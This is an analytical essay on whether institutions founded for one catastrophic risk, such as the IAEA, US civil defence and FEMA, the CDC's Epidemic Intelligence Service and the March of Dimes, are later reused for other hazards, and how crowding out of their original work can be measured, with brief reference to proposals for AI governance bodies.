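# Do Institutions Built for One Catastrophic Risk Get Reused for Others?

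## What counts as reuse and what counts as crowding out

Since 1945 governments have founded many institutions to deal with one large danger each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Civil defence offices, epidemic services and treaty secretariats were created for other hazards, such as air attack, chemical weapons and the loss of the ozone layer. When a new danger appears, officials have to decide whether to give it to an existing institution. Reuse means putting an existing institution's staff, money, equipment or legal powers to work on a hazard it was not built for. People fear that reuse will lead to crowding out, in which work on the old hazard shrinks because the new one has taken its money, staff or managers' attention.

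How often these institutions are reused or crowded out matters to anyone designing or funding one today. A legislator drafting a new agency's charter must choose between limiting its task to one hazard and wording it loosely enough that later officials can apply it to others. A foundation that funds disease surveillance would like to know whether its spending will still be useful if the next disaster is of another kind, and whether a newer, more talked-about danger will draw resources away from the programme.

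In September 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* noted that the world has governed global risks before, including nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, and called for it to govern AI too. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). As with earlier risks, such a framework could sit inside an existing organisation or could need a new one.

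*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses a strict definition of a global catastrophic risk, as one that plausibly leads to the loss of a tenth or more of the world's population. Terrorism and reactor accidents fall well short of that, but governments have built large institutions against them, and much of the evidence on reuse comes from those institutions. A looser definition of catastrophic risk is therefore more useful here: a danger that could kill people or wreck their societies on a scale that ordinary public services cannot handle.

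### The forms of reuse

An institution's mandate is the set of tasks that a law, treaty or charter gives it. In a mandate expansion, legislators or member states formally add a hazard to that set by passing a law, amending a treaty or voting on a decision. This is the easiest form of reuse to study because it leaves a dated text, but the text does not prove that anyone was hired or did the work.

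In asset reuse, managers assign staff, laboratories, data or equipment to a new hazard without changing the mandate, so no vote is needed. A laboratory that identifies influenza strains can start testing for an unfamiliar virus as soon as it has the right reagents. The advantage is speed, but this kind of reuse is hard for historians to trace because the evidence is in duty rosters and purchase orders, which may not have been kept.

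Staff also move between institutions. A biologist who has spent ten years inspecting laboratories for weapons work may take her knowledge to an AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Her old employer keeps its charter and equipment but has a vacancy. The harm depends on how many others could fill the post, and in small specialisms there may be nobody for some years. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) raised this worry about their own proposal for an international AI safety research project, which they doubted would be worthwhile if it drew safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems.

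### Copying, and the "IAEA for AI"

Although copying looks like reuse, it means that governments create a new body modelled on an old one, which carries on as before.

The best-known example is the "IAEA for AI". In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed an IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and Guterres soon backed the idea (Klein and Patrick, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Any company or government developing AI above a certain level of capability would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, enforce safety standards and restrict the release of dangerous models. Altman returned to the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, suggesting a coordinating organisation similar to the IAEA (Arab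 News, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026).

This plan would copy the IAEA's design without giving the IAEA itself a new task. If member states instead asked the IAEA to open an AI department, that would be reuse. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of such plans, makes a similar distinction between applying or adapting existing institutions to AI and creating new ones on an old pattern. It counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Some proposals don't choose between the two. Ho and colleagues, for example, describe four model bodies and leave open whether each should be new or should evolve from an existing organisation.

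The distinction between reusing an institution and copying it matters because a copy lacks what the original took decades to acquire. The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document, the basis for inspections, in 1961. It became central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the Additional Protocol, which strengthened its powers to verify, came in 1997. *International AI Institutions* cites critics who think such a slow build-up would not suit the speed of AI development. That objection applies more to copying than to reuse, because an organisation that already has inspectors, legal privileges and established access could in principle start further along, if those things suit the new problem.

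The IAEA's methods may not suit AI. Nuclear weapons need a narrow set of materials that are hard to obtain, and a programme to build them is hard to hide. Klein and Patrick point out that AI is a broad family of technologies that spreads easily, except for the most advanced chips, and that private companies drive its development. This difference weakens the case for an AI department at the IAEA about as much as it weakens the case for a replica of the agency.

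Copying an institution can still crowd out older work. The new agency asks the same foreign ministries for contributions and may recruit the same experts, so the older agency can lose money and staff even if it was never asked to take on the new hazard.

### Four choices when a new problem arises

*Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, 2013) gives a general account of how states come to prefer one of these routes. States can use the body to which everyone would naturally turn, select among several plausible bodies, change the rules of an existing one, or create a new one. They use the World Health Organization, for example, when they quickly refer a new virus such as SARS to it. In a North American trade dispute, the parties can select either the regional trade agreement or the World Trade Organization, depending on which favours them. Successive treaty revisions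 in the European Union are examples of change. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, along with much else founded after the Second World War, are examples of creation.

The scheme's predictions come from the order in which states consider the options. Jupille and colleagues assume that governments have limited foresight and accept whatever is good enough, whereas much of the older theory treated them as able to survey every possible design and pick the best. Governments first ask whether the existing institution meets some minimum standard. If it doesn't, they look at rival forums, then at rewriting the rules, and finally at founding a new body. Each step takes more effort and has a less certain result. So using an existing institution should be the most common response to a new problem, and creating one should be rare and cluster after a major crisis or the collapse of an older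 order.

Two cautions apply to extending this theory to catastrophes. First, the book tests it only on trade and commerce. Its authors think it applies more widely, but mishandling a pandemic does far more harm than missing a tariff deal. Second, states stop at the first option they find good enough, which may not work. A long record of governments turning to existing bodies would therefore show that those bodies were available and acceptable, but not that they handled the new hazard well.

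The four options also don't match the forms of reuse neatly. Sending SARS to the WHO is use in the theory's sense, but hardly reuse, since epidemics were always part of the WHO's mandate. A treaty amendment that adds a hazard is both a change and a mandate expansion. A resolution that adds the same hazard without amending the treaty is also a mandate expansion, but Jupille and colleagues reserve "change" for higher-order rules such as a founding treaty, and might well classify the resolution as use. They concede that their categories "bleed into one another".

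For AI, several observers expect states to behave as the theory predicts. Klein and Patrick think governments will more often extend the mandates of existing institutions than build new ones, and *International AI Institutions*, though its subject is new bodies, describes strong trends in the same direction. US policy also points that way. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the United States may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global structures for governing AI. International bodies depend on the money and support of certain governments, which political scientists call principals. The United States is one of them, so a new body without it would start weak.

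### Layering and conversion

When states give an existing body a new task, how they add it affects the body's old work. Two terms from Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) describe ways of adding a task. In layering, reformers keep the old rules and attach new ones to them. In conversion, the rules stay formally the same, but the people in charge interpret them to serve new ends. The YMCA, for example, began with a mainly religious mission and became a broad community organisation as new leaders took over in a more secular age.

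Layering may often leave the original task unharmed, but Mahoney and Thelen stress that additions can alter the logic of the whole. If a government adds vouchers to a system of neighbourhood schools, the schools remain, but pupils and local funding may start to drift away from them. Mahoney and Thelen also argue that defenders of an old arrangement may be able to preserve it without being able to block additions. In Europe, Social Democrats have kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but have been unable to prevent the addition of voluntary private ones. Similarly, supporters of flood protection in a parliament may be strong enough to save the flood law but too weak to keep a terrorism division out of the flood agency.

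Which route reformers take depends on how easily opponents can block a change and how much discretion officials have in applying the rules. Layering fits settings where opponents can easily block change and the rules are tightly written, while conversion needs weak opposition and room for interpretation. This theory was built on domestic politics, but extending it to hazards suggests that a treaty body whose members decide by consensus will more often add a unit or protocol than quietly change its purpose, and that a national agency with a vague statute and a determined director is more likely to be converted.

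Telling reuse from crowding out takes some care. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that scholars had defined processes such as layering and conversion without giving clear empirical indicators of them. Without such indicators, two researchers can label the same agency's history differently. Dated laws, budget lines and counts of posts are firmer evidence, and arguments about crowding out usually start with budgets.

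### Measuring crowding out

A hypothetical agency spends 100 a year, all on floods. After an attack, the government gives it another 50 a year for terrorism. The agency might leave its flood budget at 100, or its managers, under pressure to show results on terrorism, might move 20 from floods to terrorism.

| | Floods | Terrorism | Total | Floods' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
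| Flood budget left alone | 100 | 50 | 150 | 67% |
| 20 moved out of floods | 80 | 70 | 150 | 53% |

If the flood budget is left alone, floods suffer only relative crowding out, because their share falls by a third but they lose no money. Moving the 20 produces absolute crowding out, because it leaves less to spend on levees and warnings than there would have been. Critics of an agency often quote the share, perhaps because anyone can work it out from a published budget and a fall from 100 per cent to 67 sounds alarming. A falling share need not be harmful, but it can be an early warning of cuts, since the director now has a second set of ministers to please and the flood engineers are no longer the only people involved in drawing up next year's budget.

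Crowding out should be measured as the budget floods would have received without the new task, minus the budget they did receive. Comparing flood budgets before and after the attack assumes that nothing else would have changed, and something nearly always would have. Suppose the flood budget was 100 before the attack, and a run of wet winters had already persuaded the government to raise it to 120. If the attack ends that plan, the budget stays at 100 and there is no visible cut, but terrorism has cost floods 20. Now suppose instead that the government had finished its main flood defences and meant to reduce the budget from 100 to 70. If the agency's new prominence saves part of the money and floods get 80, the before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 20, even though floods have 10 more than they would have had without the attack.

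Nobody can observe the first of those numbers, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the trend in earlier years, from budget requests written before the new danger appeared, or from a similar agency that never received the extra task. None of these methods is reliable alone. Trends break, officials ask for more than they expect to get, and governments tend to pick agencies for new tasks for a reason, so the agency passed over may have been different from the start. Claims that absolute crowding out occurred, or that no crowding out occurred, deserve a good deal of doubt if they rest only on a before-and-after comparison.

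Money is also an imperfect measure of the work. The flood budget could stay at 100 while the agency's best forecasters spend their weeks on terrorism exercises. Conversely, radios bought with terrorism money also work in a flood, so an agency with 80 for floods and a new communications network may save more people than it did with 100 and an old one. The outcome that matters is how well the agency protects people from each hazard, which is harder to measure than either budget.

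### The cases that go missing

Any list of reused institutions is biased toward survivors, because bodies that took on a new hazard and lasted still have websites, anniversaries and official histories, while most of those that closed do not. Jupille and colleagues open their book with the Mixed Courts of Egypt, the world's first international tribunals for commercial disputes, which began work in 1876 and were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year by the mid-1920s. They shut in 1949, and hardly anyone remembers them. If an institution that large can be forgotten, a small preparedness office that took on too many hazards and lost its funding has little chance of being noticed.

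Refused proposals leave even less evidence. Rhodes and Kemp record that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, met resistance to efforts to widen its role to internet governance. Since nothing changed, a survey of mandate expansions would not include the episode. Some refusals are still well known, such as that of the Atomic Development Authority, a 1946 plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under one international owner, which writers on AI still discuss. Spectacular failures are also remembered, because they lead to public inquiries. The bias therefore hides the less conspicuous bad outcomes, such as a request that diplomats dropped after two meetings or an agency that a ministry absorbed.

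Counting only the institutions that survive can make reuse look more successful than it is. Suppose governments consider reusing twenty institutions for a new hazard, and member states refuse in eight cases. Of the twelve that go ahead, five manage the new hazard well, three manage it badly but survive, and four close within a decade. Someone who looks only at the eight survivors would see five successes and conclude that reuse works more often than not, but it worked in five of the twelve attempts and a quarter of the twenty proposals.

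A fair survey has to include refusals, closures, and bodies that seemed suitable for reuse but that nobody tried to reuse. It should track work on the old hazard as well as the new one, for long enough to detect a slow decline. Where possible, it should start from a full list of institutions and then identify which took on something new, as researchers have done when measuring rates of expansion across many international organisations.

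## Civil defence and epidemic control, 1945–1979

The United States built its civil defence programme for nuclear war and ended up using much of it for floods, fires and storms. The surviving records include failures, such as a bill to widen the programme's mandate that died in the Senate and a president's reversal of his own policy. In the 1970s nuclear planners worried that storm response was draining their programme, and in the 1990s reporters found that nuclear planning had taken most of the disaster agency's money.

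### From air raids to floods

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and Congress responded with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which President Harry Truman signed in January 1951. The Act created a Federal Civil Defense Administration to prepare the population for enemy attack, but did not mention helping states with peacetime disasters. According to *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts 2014), the Act barred federal spending on state and local equipment and staff, so states and cities had to pay for much of a national programme.

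Governors who paid for civil defence offices wanted some use from them in ordinary years, when they faced floods and fires rather than attack. A separate disaster law of 1950 let the federal government fill "gaps" in relief, but left most of the work to states, cities and organisations such as the Red Cross. In 1953 the federal government moved its natural-disaster programmes into the civil defence agency, and most states did the same with theirs. By 1955, Roberts reports, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia allowed their civil defence programmes to handle natural disasters too. The 1953 transfer gave the federal agency a formal role in disaster relief, but the Act behind its civil defence budget still covered only attack. The states mostly practised asset reuse, responding to natural disasters with the staff, volunteers and command posts they already had.

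Civil defence offices had mixed results in peacetime disasters. When fire destroyed hundreds of homes in the Bel-Air district of Los Angeles in the early 1960s, the city ran its response from civil defence command posts, and civil defence staff who knew the grant system got federal money for the clean-up. In Portland, Oregon, the civil defence office's warnings and communications fell short during the Columbus Day Storm of October 1962, which killed forty people across the Pacific Northwest. The city council abolished the office and its eleven full-time jobs in 1963, and the fire and police departments took over its underground command centre and evacuation plans.

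Hurricane Betsy killed at least seventy-five people in 1965, most of them in Louisiana. Civil defence workers sheltered tens of thousands of people in and around New Orleans, and floods drove 30,000 of the 40,000 residents of neighbouring St. Bernard Parish from their homes. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of nuclear civil defence, said that a faster evacuation would have saved lives and that a city so unready for a hurricane could not be ready for a nuclear attack. The city's mayor and his civil defence director denied this.

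Roberts thinks limited federal control was a strength because it let each place prepare for the dangers it faced, and he recommends the same approach to today's homeland security officials. He has solid evidence that states used the programme widely, but his evidence that they used it well is weaker. One of his cities closed its office after a bad storm, and the evidence for another is its own officials' claim that it had done a good job.

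Flood work does not explain why the nuclear programme shrank. Federal appropriations for civil defence peaked at $207.6 million in fiscal 1962, after the Berlin crisis, although states had already been using their civil defence offices for floods for years. Congress cut the figure almost in half the next year, and by fiscal 1970 it was about $70 million. These cuts came before Washington made combining the two purposes official policy. Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history FEMA commissioned, mainly blames presidents and Congress, who lost interest in civil defence whenever a crisis passed.

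### Dual use, and an attempt to end it

In 1963 the House passed a shelter bill that would have written the states' practice into law by adding natural disasters to the definition of civil defence. The Senate set the bill aside because of a quarrel with the Secretary of Defense over missile defence, so the clause on disasters did not become law.

Officials then went ahead without a new law. In 1972 the Pentagon set up a Defense Civil Preparedness Agency and told it to help states plan for natural disasters as well as attack. That August, a decision memorandum from President Nixon's National Security Council called for more "dual-use plans, procedures and preparedness" within existing legal authority. Dual use meant that one federal grant could support preparation for both attack and natural disasters. Since 1958 Washington had matched what states and localities spent on civil defence salaries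 and administration, so federal money now openly helped pay planners who spent part of their year on floods. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, described better disaster response as a bonus, since a local government that could cope with a nuclear emergency could presumably cope with a hurricane.

President Gerald Ford praised the policy in a letter of March 1975, but his administration dropped it that November. The preparedness agency had asked for $123 million for fiscal 1977. The White House budget office first proposed $40 million, then settled on $71 million on condition that states spend their grants only on nuclear preparedness. Donald Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger, argued that states should pay for their own flood planning. He cut the matching grants, along with money for rescue vehicles and for operations centres in places a nuclear attack was unlikely to reach.

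State and local directors protested that they could not afford one organisation for storms and another for war. John Davis, the agency's director, warned a House panel in February 1976 that many might stop cooperating on nuclear work because they regarded defence as a federal duty and would not spend their own money on it.

The panel's report is preserved in a White House file, Connor and Scowcroft's *U.S. Civil Defense Policy* (1976). It gives an unusually frank account of the trade-off. The panel thought local civil defence offices would not flourish unless they also helped in natural disasters, because people found it hard to take seriously an exercise for a war that might never come. But disaster work could grow until "the civil defense mission dries up", and a local office could get half its support from the federal agency while using it for civil defence only incidentally. The panel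 still chose dual use, and asked the states to strike the balance themselves.

In July 1976 Congress agreed, in Public Law 94-361, that civil defence organisations could help after other disasters without harm to their basic purpose, and it let states spend federal civil defence funds that way. The law formally expanded the agency's mandate after some twenty years of informal reuse, although it still ranked natural disasters second. The agency's budget for the year rose to $87.5 million. Officials still disagreed about what the law allowed. Bardyl Tirana, who became the agency's director in April 1977, at first wanted to restrict the money to nuclear planning, then changed his mind. That May he signed an agreement in which the governors accepted a share of the burden of attack preparedness as part of planning for all risks.

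Whether dual use crowded out nuclear preparedness depends on what the states would have done without it. If they would have spent every grant on nuclear planning, time spent on floods reduced nuclear preparedness. If Davis was right, they would have left the programme and taken their matching money with them, so allowing flood work was necessary to have any local nuclear planners at all. Congress stepped in within eight months, so nobody learned how many states would have left, and directors who wanted to keep their grants had reason to exaggerate. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and had no grant to protect, noted that states could steer federal money toward natural disasters but concluded that dual use was still the best way to build up local organisations.

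### What the two hazards shared

The parts of civil defence that served in both war and natural disasters were mostly people and communications. Sirens and warning networks can warn of floods as well as missiles. An emergency operations centre, the protected room from which officials direct police, fire and medical services, works the same way in either case. Both also require planners who know which roads flood and which hospitals have beds, and a public information office that tells people what to do. According to the House panel, these functions overlapped so much that local officials could hardly account for them separately. One statement to the 94th U.S. Congress (1975–1976) added that working on real storms kept crews' skills sharp, and that sharing these functions spared the country from maintaining a large civil defence force only for war, like the Soviet Union's.

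Evacuating for a natural disaster had less in common with evacuating for nuclear war than it seemed to. The panel expected that moving people out of the path of a flood would teach local officials something about emptying a city before an attack, but the nuclear plans of the 1970s, known as crisis relocation, went beyond what any hurricane requires. They involved moving some 135 to 140 million people out of likely target areas as international tension rose, over about three days in most places and up to a week in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Planners also had to find food, medical care and radiation protection for the evacuees, and to keep essential industries running in the emptied cities.

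Fallout shelters were the least useful part of civil defence in floods and storms. They had to keep heavy material between people and radioactive dust, so planners favoured space below ground, which is dangerous in a flood. People who flee a storm need dry buildings with room to sleep, and in 1965 St. Bernard Parish used schools and gymnasiums. By mid-1975 federal surveyors had listed 230 million public shelter spaces in existing structures, but only about a third of the population could have reached one because of where they were. Some of those buildings were doubtless useful in a storm, but the survey and the shielding were not. Few people built shelters at home. In March 1960, thirty-five states and sixty-six cities reported a total of 1,565 home fallout shelters to Congress.

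### The merger into FEMA

By 1976 three agencies shared federal emergency work. Nixon had abolished the White House's Office of Emergency Preparedness in 1973. Its disaster relief went to the housing department, and its planning for wartime government went to the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies. Civil defence stayed in the Pentagon. Each agency had its own regional offices, and state directors who ran everything from one office complained about dealing with all three. A congressional committee under Senator William Proxmire recommended a single agency, and Jimmy Carter, a former governor, proposed one in June 1978.

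The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) opened on April 1, 1979, and took over the three older agencies that July. It also took on federal flood insurance, fire prevention, dam safety, earthquake programmes and the response to the consequences of terrorist attacks. Carter wanted it to work on an "all hazards" basis, planning for the functions that any disaster requires, such as warning, evacuation and public information. His staff expected the merger to save $10 million to $15 million a year and cut about 300 jobs.

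The Pentagon opposed the plan, which Charles Duncan, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote rested on the "erroneous assumption" that civil defence and natural disaster work had to be linked operationally. He predicted that it would submerge civil defence in an agency focused on natural disasters. Carter's compromise gave the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council oversight of FEMA's civil defence policy. This oversight probably mattered more than anyone expected, because hurricane relief had the support of governors and members of Congress but no cabinet department with a comparable right to review FEMA's plans.

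Duncan's prediction looked sound at first. Carter had endorsed crisis relocation in September 1978, but Congress gave civil defence only $100 million for fiscal 1980. Yoshpe calculates that this was the lowest sum since 1951, adjusted for inflation.

### Nuclear spending and Hurricane Andrew

Ronald Reagan then tried to revive the programme. Time's *Dig a Hole* reported that he had budgeted $252 million for civil defence in the coming year, 90 per cent more than in fiscal 1982, and that the programme centred on crisis relocation. FEMA drew up a seven-year plan that would have cost $4.2 billion. The revival did not last. While Reagan was still in office, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* complained that budget cuts had in effect ended relocation planning and had slashed or halted work on shelters and operations centres.

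*Disaster Agency Focused Mainly on Nuclear War* (Lipman and Jaspin, 1993), published by the Cox newspapers in February 1993, reported that FEMA had spent most of its time and money over the previous decade on a top-secret $1.3 billion programme to keep the government running during a nuclear war. The public budget alone gave the impression that nuclear preparedness was withering inside FEMA, as Duncan had feared. Only twenty members of Congress had clearance to know about the programme, which included a communications network with 300 vehicles in five mobile units. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Aid Agency Linked to Secret Program* (1993), the newspapers calculated that FEMA spent almost $12 on the programme for every $1 on responding to disasters.

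According to the journalists' association IRE (1993), the Palm Beach Post investigated because FEMA had been slow to help after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992.

If $1.3 billion is the larger side of the twelve-to-one ratio, the smaller side is only about $110 million over ten years. That is far too little to include the federal money that goes to states and households after major disasters, so the comparison must leave out most relief payments. Even a ratio this lopsided doesn't prove that the secret programme took money from hurricane work. Congress approved the money for national security, and without the programme it might well have spent it on some other defence project. But the same director and senior staff ran both kinds of work. If the secret programme took most of the agency's time, as Lipman and Jaspin reported, preparation for hurricanes is likely to have suffered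 even if its budget did not. The three hundred radio vehicles would also have been useful to counties hit by storms, but secrecy makes such equipment hard to lend.

*How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* makes the opposite complaint, that governors and state emergency managers had been diverting civil defence and mobilisation money to natural disasters since the 1950s. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different money. The grants went to the states, which spent them on the floods they faced every year. The secret programme stayed in Washington, under officials who answered to the Pentagon and the National Security Council. On this evidence, each part of an all-hazards agency tends to favour the hazard that most worries whoever controls its money.

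After the Cold War, Congress shifted the law toward natural disasters. A 1993 House bill proposed to redirect FEMA's mission to all disasters, natural or man-made, and to merge its civil defence powers with its disaster powers. In October 1994 Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act and moved the provisions it kept into the main body of disaster law (U.S. Code, 2014). After the attacks of September 2001, terrorism became the focus of emergency management (CNA, 2026).

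### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

Fear of attack also led the United States to expand its ability to investigate disease. The Communicable Disease Center (CDC), now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, grew out of a wartime unit that fought malaria. It opened in 1946 as a minor federal office far from Washington and had to persuade Congress and the states to fund it and let it work on diseases that insects do not carry. In 1951, during the Korean War, its chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains doctors and other health workers to trace outbreaks in the field. The case for it was that an enemy might spread disease in American cities and that too few people in the country could recognise what was happening.

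A germ attack would at first look much like a natural outbreak, and investigators would study it in the same way, by finding the patients, working out what they had in common and tracing the source. Langmuir's officers could therefore train on ordinary epidemics and be useful while they did so. Civil defence planners could rehearse a nuclear attack only as a war game, and responding to storms in the meantime gave them practice in just some of the skills they would need. When two tasks are as similar as investigating a germ attack and investigating a natural outbreak, reuse interferes very little with an institution's original purpose and may be the only way to keep it prepared.

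It is less clear how much the rest of public health gained. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, attributes part of the CDC's growth to concern about biological warfare and to expanding vaccination. The agency became responsible for the federal response to disease in 1950 and set up a national network of laboratories for identifying bacterial strains in 1951. It oversaw programmes against polio from 1955 and influenza from 1957, and took on tuberculosis in 1960. By 1970, when it changed its name to the Center for Disease Control, it also worked on smoking, nutrition, accidents and chronic illness, according to *Epidemiological surveillance*.

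Other historians have argued that Cold War biodefence did little for public health. They are partly right. Outbreak investigators do not staff county clinics or clean water supplies, and health officials who win money by pointing to germ warfare may lose it when the fear passes. The CDC's growth does not clearly count against this view, because vaccination was expanding at the same time and the 1957 influenza pandemic would have required a federal response even if no one in Washington had worried about biological weapons. War fears probably gave the country outbreak investigators sooner than it would otherwise have had them, but the evidence is weak that they did much more for local health departments or the general health of the population.

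### The polio foundation after the vaccine

Nuclear war and epidemics remained threats while these agencies took on other work, but polio, the disease the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis was created to fight, nearly disappeared. Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity in 1938, and its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, depended on thousands of volunteers. In 1955 trials showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers at about this time and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* uses this history to raise the question of what happens to volunteers' energy once they have done their job.

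The foundation's leaders chose to look for another cause rather than close the organisation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, they first broadened the mission, and lost donations, volunteers and public support. In 1958 its executives chose both birth defects and arthritis, and the foundation recovered only after it narrowed its work to birth defects. In 1959 they hired Virginia Apgar, the physician who devised the standard test of a newborn's health, to help manage a $6.1 million research programme, and she became the foundation's most popular spokesperson.

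The false start is informative because the foundation had little to reuse besides goodwill. It had no legal powers or inspectors, and parents who had collected dimes against polio had no obligation to collect them for health in general. A government agency can survive a vague mission for years on its appropriation, but a charity finds out much sooner whether its supporters care about the new hazard.

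The foundation did not stop its polio work at once. In January 1960 Eleanor Roosevelt, the founder's widow, wrote a newspaper column about the opening of its first birth defects centre, at a children's hospital in Columbus, Ohio (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960). She said the polio programme had to continue because people who skipped their injections were still catching the disease and earlier patients would need care for a long time. She was hardly a neutral witness, and she gave no figures for how the money was divided. Some decline in polio spending would have been reasonable anyway, since there were fewer new patients. People already paralysed by polio were most exposed to the change, because the vaccine could not help them and they still needed the foundation's money.

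The foundation renamed itself the March of Dimes Birth Defects Foundation in 1976. By its own account, its main campaign since 2003 has been against premature birth.

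## International weapons bodies after Chernobyl and the Cold War

International weapons inspectorates are harder to reuse than civil defence offices. Congress could add floods to those offices' work with one law, but changing an inspectorate's work needs the agreement of dozens of governments, including some that it inspects. Governments nonetheless widened the IAEA's work three times between 1986 and 2002, and the United States turned a programme for dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons into one that also equips disease laboratories. In 2007 the UN closed its only standing team of biological weapons inspectors, and the treaty that bans those weapons still has no inspectorate.

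### The IAEA after Chernobyl, Iraq and September 2001

The IAEA's founding statute of 1957 required it to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that nuclear material and equipment supplied with its help did not end up in weapons. The statute also let the agency write safety standards, but a government that built reactors without its help could ignore them.

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. The news came out two days later, after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Diplomats drafted two treaties over the summer, and the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification obliges a country to report any accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The Convention on Assistance lets a country facing a radiation emergency ask for help through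 the IAEA, which keeps track of the experts and equipment that other governments are willing to lend.

The diplomats could work this fast because much of the drafting was already done. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, IAEA experts had written guidelines on both subjects, which governments had been content to leave as advice. The treaties also imposed few obligations. The IAEA became a clearing house for warnings and offers of help, but it gained no right to inspect a reactor for safety or to shut one down.

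Iraq's nuclear programme led to the next expansion. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared at Tuwaitha, its main research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the inspectors learned that Iraqi scientists had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The agency's staff separated the possible remedies that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new consent. The first group included wiping surfaces at declared sites to look for traces of undeclared work, and the agency went ahead with these remedies in 1995. The second group included visits to places where a country had declared no nuclear material, and these went into the Additional Protocol of 1997. Each country signs the protocol separately, and Iraq was still preparing to sign in 2007. The protocol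 is an example of layering, since the old inspection agreements remain in force and a government can refuse the addition.

After the attacks of September 2001, governments feared that terrorists might steal nuclear material or sabotage a reactor. The IAEA had kept a database of smuggled material since 1995, and a 1980 convention already required countries to guard nuclear material in international transit. In March 2002 the agency's board approved a plan, paid for by voluntary donations, to help countries protect nuclear sites and radioactive sources. In 2005 the members of the 1980 convention agreed to extend it to material in domestic use and storage, but the amendment didn't take effect until 2016, after two-thirds of them had ratified it.

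Each of these steps followed a shock, needed the consent of governments and kept the agency within nuclear matters. Much of the new work required radiation scientists and nuclear engineers, whom the agency already employed or could easily find.

It is harder to tell whether the expansion took money from weapons inspection. Member states held the IAEA's regular budget roughly flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, while the amount of nuclear material to inspect grew, so any new task had to compete with inspection or find donors. But the same governments were holding down the budgets of other UN bodies in those years, and would probably have frozen the IAEA's even if Chernobyl had never happened. Funding nuclear security through donations protected the inspection budget but left the security work dependent on what a few rich countries chose to give each year.

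The work of the IAEA's laboratories has moved further from nuclear danger than that of its inspectors. Since 1964 the agency has run a joint division with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that applies nuclear techniques to farming. The division's scientists used radioactive labels to detect antibodies in animals' blood, then switched as enzymes and fluorescent dyes began to replace those labels. They supplied test kits and training to veterinary laboratories during the campaign against rinderpest, a cattle plague that veterinary authorities declared eradicated in 2011.

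In 2020 the agency applied its experience of equipping laboratories to COVID-19, sending testing machines and supplies to more than 120 countries in what it called the largest assistance operation in its history. That June it also launched ZODIAC, a scheme to link national laboratories that watch for diseases passing from animals to people. The COVID operation cost tens of millions of euros, mostly from special donations, when the agency's regular budget was a little under €400 million a year. The operation was large for the agency but small relative to global testing, which ran to hundreds of millions of tests.

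Member states did not have to amend the IAEA's statute for the laboratories' new work, because it already gave the agency the aim of enlarging atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity". The weapons inspectors belong to a different department, and they kept travelling through the lockdowns, sometimes on chartered aircraft. The laboratories show that loose wording can make reuse easy, but that the result may be modest when the new work remains a sideline.

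### Cooperative Threat Reduction

The United States had more freedom to change a programme that it paid for itself. As the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons lay in what would soon be four countries. A law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping to secure and destroy them. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent their warheads to Russia. The programme, later known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, kept paying to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines.

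The Soviet Union had also run a large secret germ weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty's members did not detect it, and defectors revealed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The programme left behind factories, unpaid scientists and collections of dangerous microbes in poorly guarded institutes. Cooperative Threat Reduction paid to dismantle an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and then for locks and alarms at laboratories that kept strains of plague and anthrax. Those laboratories often diagnosed outbreaks among local people and livestock too, so the Pentagon later gave them modern diagnostic equipment and systems for reporting cases.

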